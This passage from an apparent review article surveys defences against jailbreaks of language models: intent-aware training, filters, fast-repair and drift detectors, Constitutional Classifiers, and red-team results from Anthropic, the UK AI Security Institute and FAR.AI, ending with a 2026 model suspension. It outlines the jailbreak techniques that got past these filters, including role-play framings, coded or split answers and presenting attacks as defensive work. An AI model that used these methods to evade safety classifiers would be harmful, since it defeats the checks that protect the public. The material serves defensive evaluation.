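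Automated search succeeded against a defence that relies on a hidden test prompt 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% of the time with full information, so most of its success came from repeated attempts. On a subset of tasks that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants between them succeeded in all.

Nasr and colleagues blame the misleading original results on fixed test sets. Developers often design a defence with known attacks in mind and then test it on similar ones, so a low attack success rate may show only that the defence fits those examples. They compare this with image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks failed in the same way. Generating new attacks against the current model throughout training did help there, but it protected only against the kinds of attack used.

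These results show that the defences can be broken, but not how hard this would be for a typical attacker. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed their attacks a lot of computing power, and their search against the detectors used confidence scores that an outsider often could not get. They accept that detectors are still useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

### Judging the intent of a request

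Pratap and colleagues recommend defences based on a prompt's purpose instead of its wording. Two other teams had already tested such defences.

In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) trained models to state the intent of every request before answering it. They gave a larger model 100 jailbreak prompts, each paired with the plain harmful request behind it. For each pair, the larger model wrote a short explanation of what the prompt was asking for, followed by a safe reply. The training data also contained at least five times as many harmless requests, with their intent stated in the same format, so that the trained models would not learn to associate stating the intent with refusing.

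The table gives the success rates of three attacks before and after this training. An answer counted as a success only if an automated judge gave it ten out of ten for harmfulness.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 88% → 19% | 99% → 22% | 98% → 40% |
| Nested fiction | 49% → 0% | 63% → 6% | 86% → 0% |
| Template with an optimised string | 90% → 7% | 99% → 49% | 63% → 0% |

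Ordinary safety training on plain harmful requests left PAIR's success rate at 96% or higher on all three models. Asking a model to analyse intent, without training it to do so, reduced the rate to between 32% and 89%. Comparing the new method with ordinary safety training does not isolate the effect of stating the intent, because only the new method's training data included jailbreak prompts.

The defence did little harm to performance on other tasks. Scores on three reasoning benchmarks changed by between −4.8 and +1.9 percentage points. On 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words, over-refusal fell for Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, whereas ordinary safety training increased it substantially. A model that has to state what a question is about seems less likely to react to a single alarming word.

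The strict definition of success makes the remaining risk look smaller than it is. GPT-4.1 mini's answers under PAIR still had an average harmfulness of 6.5 out of ten. The attacks were also general-purpose methods with limited budgets, and none was designed to make the model misstate the intent. Someone with the model's files can also alter its internal activity to suppress refusals. Yeo and colleagues found that this still often worked on their models, although it required a stronger intervention that made the answers less accurate.

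*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks each request in two ways and blocks it if either check fails. The direct check judges whether the request is harmful. In the indirect check, a language model breaks the request down into a structured outline, then the system reconstructs the request from the outline alone and compares the result with the original. If important content is missing, the original may have been written to hide something. The rewriting guardrail of Broomfield and colleagues also restates the request, but it tests whether the model refuses the new version, while DoubtProbe tests whether the restatement has lost content.

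In tests with Qwen2.5-72B, DoubtProbe had the best balance between blocking attacks and answering harmless requests. The role-play column shows results for 390 prompts built from role-play templates that users had shared publicly.

| Defence | Average attack success | Role-play attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 42.8% | 0.1% |
| SelfDefend (judges intent) | 8.7% | 37.4% | 3.5% |
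| Goal Prioritization (safety instruction) | 6.0% | 32.6% | 5.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 (classifier) | 2.6% | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 0.4% | 1.5% | 96.4% |
| DoubtProbe | 3.3% | 24.9% | 1.9% |

SmoothLLM stopped nearly all attacks here, but only by refusing almost everything. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, it barely changed the attack success rate. The two teams must have configured or scored it very differently, so a defence's name alone is a poor guide to its performance.

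DoubtProbe added only about 5% to the response time, because its checks run while the model prepares an answer. With Llama-3.1-70B in place of Qwen, it let through 4.4% of attacks and refused 4.6% of harmless requests.

The system did worst against semantic attacks. It reduced the success rate of optimised attacks to 0% and of attacks written as program code to 0.1%, but a quarter of the role-play prompts still succeeded. Yin and colleagues explain that a coherent role-play passes through the outline and reconstruction largely intact, so the comparison shows no missing content. Used alone, the indirect check left the role-play success rate at 42.3%, almost the same as with no defence, and the direct judgement of intent left it at 32.6%. The system blocks whatever either check rejects, so the two together should have left at least 32.1%, but the reported figure is 24.9%. The verdicts must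 have varied between runs, or the components must have behaved differently in the separate tests.

Yin and colleagues also ran three automated attacks that could revise their prompts in response to DoubtProbe. The attacks started from 100 harmful requests and succeeded 4%, 10% and 22% of the time. DoubtProbe therefore did far better than the earlier defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, but the attacks were again general-purpose methods not tailored to it. An attacker who knew DoubtProbe's design would have reason to use coherent stories, its known weakness.

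### Fast repair after a few examples

If some attacks will always get through, developers can try to limit how long each one keeps working. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on six kinds of jailbreak. They took one successful example of each kind, had a language model generate about 1,000 similar prompts from it, and trained an input filter on these prompts and harmless ones.

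Averaged over three models, attacks of the same kinds succeeded 99.6% less often than before, and altered versions that the filter had not been trained on succeeded 93.6% less often. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. The average attack success rate was about 1.3% with the generated prompts and 12% without them. All the altered versions were variants of known attacks, such as the same method with a different code, so the experiment shows that one example can protect against much of a family of attacks, but not that it protects against other families.

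The models in that experiment are now old, but developers have since applied the idea to live systems. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that the Shenzhen company Sangfor Technologies updates this way. When staff confirm a new kind of attack or harmful content, they supply at least 30 examples. AI agents then generate about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless, focus on those the current filter gets wrong, and retrain it. A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by the old method. Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language for which the agents could not generate good examples.

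On role-play prompts, the original filter's main fault was over-refusal. It blocked 97.4% of harmful prompts but also 66.9% of harmless ones. After the repair, it blocked 97.7% of harmful prompts and 1.7% of harmless ones. The filter evidently learned from the harmless half of the training data that role-play alone is not a sign of harm.

The Sangfor results also show that repairing a filter against one threat helps little with the next. Ming and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms into one number, where 100 is perfect. The last of the six threats in their study disguised requests in mathematical symbols. The original filter scored 58 on this threat. Five repairs for other threats raised its score only to 69, and the repair for this threat then raised it to 97. Three of the five earlier repairs were for new kinds of harmful content, so a large improvement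 was perhaps unlikely, but the other two were for new ways of framing requests.

### Detectors that keep up with changing attacks

A filter also gets worse if nobody updates it. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on jailbreaks from early 2023 and tested it on prompts from the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining it every week on its own classifications, with no new human labels, reduced the misses from about 4% to 0.3% at a setting that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 1,000. Retraining on correct human labels did no better.

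This works only while attacks change gradually. If the detector mistakes a completely new attack for a harmless prompt, it will learn that mistake in the next round. Piet and colleagues therefore added a second method that does not depend on the wording. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others in turn and checks whether the model answers those too. This method found some attacks that the retrained detector had missed.

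Both results apply less well to semantic attacks. The dataset contains only reusable templates into which a user can insert any request, and most of its jailbreaks come from 76 of them. Piet and colleagues left out more than 1,000 role-play stories written for a single purpose. Their second method could not catch such a story, because it detects only framings that elicit several kinds of harm. They also assumed that attackers would not try to evade the detector.

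Before developers can repair a filter, they have to notice the attack. Suppose a new attack succeeds 100 times a day. If it takes two weeks to notice and 20 hours to repair, it will succeed almost 1,500 times, only about 80 of them during the repair. Automatic detection can shorten the delay, but only for attacks that look unusual. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updates its filter when an input differs enough from the training data. In the tests by Ming and colleagues, two kinds of misinformation never triggered an update because the text looked ordinary. A fluent semantic attack could escape detection for the same reason.

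*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses harmful answers to identify new attacks. If a prompt gets past the input check but the output check catches the answer, the system adds the prompt to a store of known attacks. When the store started empty, the detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. With a store already filled from public collections and research papers, the system detected about 94% of attacks, including every prompt from two well-known role-play templates. It detected only 70% to 77% of PAIR's prompts, which vary more in wording. The protected models were old and weakly defended. The system also doesn't store attacks that get past both checks.

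Training a filter on a new threat can also make it worse at detecting older ones, and retraining it on everything is expensive, according to *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026). The paper proposes a separate detector for each new threat, with a router that chooses between them. Sangfor avoids this decline by retraining its small filter from scratch at each update, using all the data it has kept. Its staff also confirm every new threat by hand, partly to stop attackers from feeding the system misleading examples.

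Peng and colleagues point out that fast repair suits some kinds of misuse much better than others. It can work well if an attacker needs many conversations to do serious damage, or if people tend to try a new jailbreak on minor requests first, because developers then have time to respond. If a single answer could cause substantial harm, the repair may come too late.

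## Red-team campaigns against deployed models

If a repair would come too late, the developer has to make the first successful attack hard to achieve. Companies and governments test this with red-team campaigns, in which skilled people spend days or months trying to break a commercial model's safeguards. They see how the system responds and adjust their next attempt. Some campaigns are bounty programmes, which pay participants for successful attacks.

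A red-team campaign measures the effort needed to succeed, in hours, attempts or dollars. An attack success rate is not very informative here, because most attempts fail before someone finds a method that works. In one campaign against Anthropic's filters, participants sent 695,000 queries and found 13 serious weaknesses, or about one for every 53,000 queries. Yet with four of the 13, participants could get detailed answers to every forbidden question on the campaign's list.

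### Filters trained from written rules

Those filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are the subject of the best-documented campaigns. Anthropic developed them to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe four steps:

1. The developers write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the system should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, it blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals and allows explanations of school chemistry.
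2. A language model that has not learned to refuse writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. The developers vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also writes new attacks based on descriptions of known techniques.
4. The developers train one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. They add harmless material so that the classifiers learn not to block too much.

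The output classifier works while the model is still writing. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. By the end of training, the estimate after token t is the highest so far,

pₜ = max( σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ) ),

where zᵢ is the classifier's raw score after token i and σ converts a score into a probability. The maximum can never fall, which matches how the filter operates, since later text cannot reverse a decision to stop.

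Checking the output reduces the need to foresee framings. A filter that checks only prompts has to recognise a harmful request in every story, role or justification, but a useful answer has to contain the information the attacker wants in some form. Instructions for making a nerve agent involve the same materials and steps whether the user asked for them in a poem or in the role of a safety inspector. The constitution therefore lists kinds of information, which are far fewer than the possible framings.

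An output classifier can miss a harmful answer if an attacker asks the model to reply in code, so Sharma and colleagues also trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up coded communication. With output checks, defenders have to foresee ways of disguising the answer instead of every framing of the request. These checks help less when the harm depends on how someone uses a text, as with a polite letter that a fraudster sends to a victim. They also do not solve the problem that Glukhov and colleagues described, in which a user collects harmless components in separate conversations.

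### The first bounty programme

Anthropic published the results of its first programme in January 2025. It had invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part over two months. They tried to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by prototype classifiers, to answer ten questions about weapons. The top reward was $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which here meant one method that got answers to all ten. An answer counted if an automated grader gave it at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

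None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and only nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained answers to more than five, and no participant obtained answers to more than six across all their reports. A software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer had made one report appear to contain answers to all ten. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, mostly for partial successes.

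The published total of more than 3,000 hours is an estimate. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into fixed time slots, counted the slots in which each participant had used the system, and calibrated the result against participants' self-reported hours from a survey. This gave a mean estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They acknowledge that the self-reports may have made the estimate too high. The total averages about 26 hours per active participant, and many participants presumably began by trying the same things, so it is not equivalent to one expert working for 4,720 hours.

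The prototype achieved this by refusing too much. It would have blocked about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so the result does not show that a usable product could resist the same effort.

The grader was also easier to beat than the classifiers. In many of the best-scoring reports, red-teamers had reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, or had elicited very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected details. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested.

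Simon Willison, a software developer, objected to the goal of a single universal jailbreak, arguing that a method that answered only some of the questions would still reveal concerning gaps. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because their main concern is people without expertise, who would need reliable help with many steps. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting detailed help with each step of a ten-step process, the chance of getting it for all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This reasoning is much less reassuring about a trained chemist who is missing only one step, which is the case where Willison's objection is strongest.

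Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. They tested it on 5,681 attacks that used techniques absent from its training data. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. This is good evidence that they generalise to unfamiliar attacks, although the attacks came from the same team as the defence and did not adapt to its responses. The classifiers also increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. A version with the original, broader constitution wrongly flagged about 1.74% of traffic.

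### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system with these classifiers for a week. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours in total on more than 300,000 chat interactions. The page's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so the count probably leaves out anyone who didn't pass it.

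Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Another came close to finding one, but had to give the model parts of the final answer. The four shared $55,000. The most successful strategies included role-play, which is a semantic attack, and several ways of disguising the answer to make it harder for the classifier to recognise.

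Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. The grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the week, although in a live product it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses. But a determined attacker would have more than a week and might have more at stake than a $20,000 prize.

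### The 2026 successor

Further attacks on the first-generation classifiers revealed a weakness in checking prompts and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful request through a longer text, or had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. These attacks often made the answers worse. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Because the loss varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find versions that reduce answer quality less.

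Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers, so they added a cheaper first stage that passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the protected model has already computed. In its simplest form, it estimates the probability of harm after token t as

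pₜ = σ( w · ψₜ + b ),

where ψₜ is the model's internal activity at that point, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Because this calculation is so simple, the probe can check all traffic at almost no cost. It sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The combination catches more attacks than either does alone, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

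Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that a model's internal activity is much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. It is still possible, since some of the attacks in *HARC* suppressed the internal harm signal.

Cunningham and colleagues ran red-team campaigns against four versions of the system. They counted a method as a serious weakness if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

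| System | Red-team queries | Serious weaknesses | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Ordinary traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Participants took an average of 27 hours to find each of the first-generation system's four universal jailbreaks, which covered all eight questions. They took 100 hours to find one in the exchange classifier. They found none in the last two systems, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did break the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak.

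The final system had the lowest rate of weaknesses per query, but the counts are small. If it had been as weak as the first generation, testers would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The count is also too small to show a difference between the final system and the two before it. The systems tested in the campaigns also protected different models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards for the later systems.

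The evidence on running costs and refusals is clearer. The final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the version published in 2025. Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from an earlier system with different rules. In the direct comparison, the flag rate fell by only about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate systems had lower flag rates. Even so, flagging one query in 2,000 is practical, while the prototype's 44% rate was not.

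Averages over all traffic don't show which users are most affected. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in refusals for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than other classifiers did. The low average also depends on the classifiers in these campaigns covering only weapons. A constitution for fraud or manipulation would have to separate harmful content from far more ordinary conversation.

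### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation, attacks models from several companies, often with the developer's cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken models' answers were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. AISI's review of the year adds that tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities.

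Some systems had nevertheless become much harder to break. AISI attacked two models, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in about 10 minutes using a publicly known attack, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Two models are not enough to establish a trend, and AISI does not name them or say whether they came from the same developer.

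Xander Davies, who leads the red team, calls the time needed to break a model a rough metric. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk he gave that month, he also said that his team's methods become more sophisticated whenever defences improve (Davies, 2025). A model that took the later team seven hours to break may therefore be more resistant than one that took the earlier team seven hours.

Protection also varied within a single model, with one taking about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. This helps explain why a company can report strong safeguards while users post successful jailbreaks within days of a release, since the reports and the jailbreaks may concern different subjects. Across developers, the time to break recent models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

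AISI found little evidence that models become harder to break simply by becoming more capable. It compared each model's resistance in a public competition to attack AI agents with its score on a test of scientific knowledge. In a straight-line fit, differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the large improvements to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and additional training. The weak correlation is consistent with this explanation but does not test it, because AISI had no comparable measure of how much each company had invested.

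AISI has continued to break newer models in 2026. In February, it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team sending thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed system until it gave a forbidden answer.

The Decoder reported that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including tasks with several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

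OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was tested in several rounds before release. According to the security company Penligent's account of the system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, some within hours. The jailbreaks apparently did not reduce the model's skill at the forbidden tasks. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the reported attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. Fixing the known jailbreaks evidently did not protect the model against new ones, even though the attackers and the subject stayed the same.

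### The FAR.AI leaderboard

AISI's published times come from different models, subjects and dates, so they are a poor basis for comparing developers. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI published a comparison of four companies' models under the same attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the main results, and the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, explains the method.

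The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them instead of copying published prompts. Out of more than 100 million possible combinations, the team tested 1,000 chosen at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks.

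Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested them in three stages:

1. It tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least half.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 other requests, again keeping those that worked on at least half.
3. It tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain, and called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75%.

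| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. The expert's choices raised success rates mainly where random search had already found weaknesses, so expertise made known weaknesses easier to exploit but did not reveal a different set.

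The dollar figures for the two weaker models depend on how one counts. The figures in the table divide what the team spent by the number of jailbreaks it found. A second method estimates what an attacker would spend to find and confirm one reliable jailbreak, roughly as

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried before success × attempts per combination,

with an adjustment for near-duplicates. By this method, Grok 4.5 cost $102 to $206 and Gemini 3.1 Pro $307 to $581, in the domains where they broke. The announcement's lowest figure, $24 for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity, becomes $206. Either way, the gap between the weaker and stronger models remains very large.

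FAR.AI reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held", meaning that none of the 1,500 combinations worked on 75% of the requests in any domain. A combination that worked on half of them would not have counted, although it could still help an attacker. The team left out adaptive attacks, which it considers especially effective against the strongest models, because they would have cost too much to run at this scale. It also tested the models only in chat, not as agents that use tools or carry out long tasks.

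The figure of over $14,000 is a statistical bound based on finding no successes, not a price anyone has paid for a jailbreak. It applies to an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit and picking combinations at random. FAR.AI assigns the same bound of $14,200 to every case in which it found no successes, so the figure cannot show which of the two stronger models is harder to break.

FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with AISI's because the tests differed. AISI's experts developed attacks on GPT-5.6 and tested them on long cybersecurity tasks, whereas FAR.AI sent a fixed set of prompts after OpenAI had patched the weaknesses reported before launch. Claude Fable 5 had also returned only two weeks earlier from a suspension over a cybersecurity jailbreak. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the jailbreak has since been addressed.

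Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, including the two weaker ones. But in a check against human labels, the automated judges missed a third of the successful biology answers. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. The expert's combinations still reached the threshold on the older Grok 4.3, producing ten universal jailbreaks in biology. They produced none on Grok 4.5, so its protection probably improved. However, the absence of universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence of protection in biology than in cybersecurity, where the judges missed 11% of successes.

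The same framings worked on Grok 4.5 in chemistry but failed in biology. Its developer had apparently protected biology without making the model resistant to the framings themselves, as one would expect if it used a content filter. Such a filter can stop unforeseen attacks, but only on the subjects it covers.

The two stronger models also resisted many combinations that their developers had probably never seen. This supports the hypothesis in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that defenders can prepare for new mixtures of known techniques. But FAR.AI could only test each complete system from outside, so it cannot tell how much of the protection came from training and how much from filters. It attributes the models' resistance to more than a year of work on layered defences, and recommends that other developers adopt the same publicly described methods.

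### The limits of an unsuccessful search

A campaign that finds no jailbreaks shows that finding one would take more effort than the participants put in, at least for people with similar skills and tools. It doesn't show how many jailbreaks remain. A model with one undiscovered jailbreak and a model with a thousand could both survive 1,700 hours of testing if each jailbreak were hard enough to find. The number matters to a developer, who can fix one weakness much more easily than a thousand.

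Participants in Anthropic's public challenge found no universal weakness in the classifiers during the first five days, but found one within the next two. The classifiers had not changed, so the first five days had not shown that they lacked such a weakness.

Successful campaigns also don't give a reliable count of a system's weaknesses. A participant who has earned the reward has little reason to look for a second method, and several winning prompts may be variants of one method. Cunningham and colleagues report 13 serious weaknesses in the first generation but don't say how many separate causes they had, so fixing one cause might have removed most of them or only one.

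The hours taken in different campaigns can't be compared directly either. Bounty hunters took 30 hours to find the one serious weakness in Anthropic's latest classifiers, and AISI took six hours to break GPT-5.5, but the groups had different skills, asked about different subjects and defined success differently. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, points out that there is still no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models.

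## Misuse records and the 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, a commercial AI model, because of a reported jailbreak. Users lost access for almost three weeks while Anthropic and the government publicly disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. The dispute arose because there was no agreed way to judge safeguards.

### The release and suspension of Fable 5

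Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic rated better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead.

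According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Outside organisations had not found one either, although AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first test. One partner sent single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. Anthropic later put the total red-teaming at thousands of hours.

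The classifiers also blocked a lot of harmless work. Anthropic had deliberately set them to be cautious, and they intervened in slightly under 5% of sessions. The weapons classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged about one query in 2,000. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's classifiers covered more subjects, but Fable 5's classifiers probably disrupted ordinary users much more.

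Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak. It aimed to make them so slow and costly to develop that it could detect them before attackers used them widely. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic to the two models for 30 days.

Within three days, the government learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite the classifiers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop providing either model to foreign nationals anywhere unless it had a licence. In his letter, Lutnick mentioned possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries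 of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, called the bypass narrow. The company said the technique amounted to a request for defensive work on existing code and had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass.

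Anthropic's fuller account of 30 June, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tried the same task on eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could write such code.

These comparisons are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what attackers might have obtained with the same technique on harder problems, where Fable 5 was more capable than the other models. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but its own product was at stake.

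The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

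The main technical change was a new classifier, which blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. At exactly 99%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic adds that an answer that gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might well notice someone who triggered the classifier dozens of times. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it does not measure how well the classifier handles other ways of presenting an attack as defensive work.

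The new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging more often than the old one. During the suspension, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that classifiers cannot separate offensive from defensive skill finely enough to close this kind of gap. He thought Anthropic could either stop trying to block such requests or take away much of Fable 5's ability to code. The increase in false alarms suggests that the fix took away some of that ability.

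### Whether any bypass makes a safeguard inadequate

Anthropic argued that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a model available to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying that standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. Red-teaming evidence supports the second point. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by the end of 2025, so a rule against any bypass would have excluded all of them, whether or not a proof like Vassilev's holds.

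Supporters of the government described a different kind of case. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

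On this account, the government objected to a serious bypass that the developer would not fix, which is much less demanding than requiring a model to have no bypasses. The two sides may have disagreed more about the facts than about the standard. Sacks may have been referring to the exploit code that Anthropic considered routine, but outsiders would need to see Amazon's report to judge which description is fairer.

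It is also unclear whether the government was applying any general standard. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Relations had already broken down because Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

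It is still reasonable to take narrow bypasses seriously. In his letter, Lutnick was concerned with foreign intelligence services, which employ experts and may need a model's help with only one difficult step, which would not require a universal jailbreak. Skilled attackers could also use a narrow bypass as a starting point for a broader one.

The best argument against counting every bypass against a developer is that doing so would discourage caution. Anthropic's classifiers block harmful and ambiguous requests, and also some that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Someone who gets an answer to a request within the margin has bypassed the classifier without obtaining anything dangerous. A wider margin makes the model safer, but it also increases the number of requests for which a bypass is possible. A developer that let everyone use its model to search for vulnerabilities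 would have no bypasses of this kind to report.

Anthropic classified all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor ones of this type. But a developer that decides where the margin lies and then judges whether a bypass stayed within it has an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor. A standard shared with other companies and governments would reduce this problem. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and its initial proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

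- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- breadth, or how many distinct offensive tasks it works for;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little skill and effort an attack would need;
- discoverability, or how easily someone could obtain the technique.

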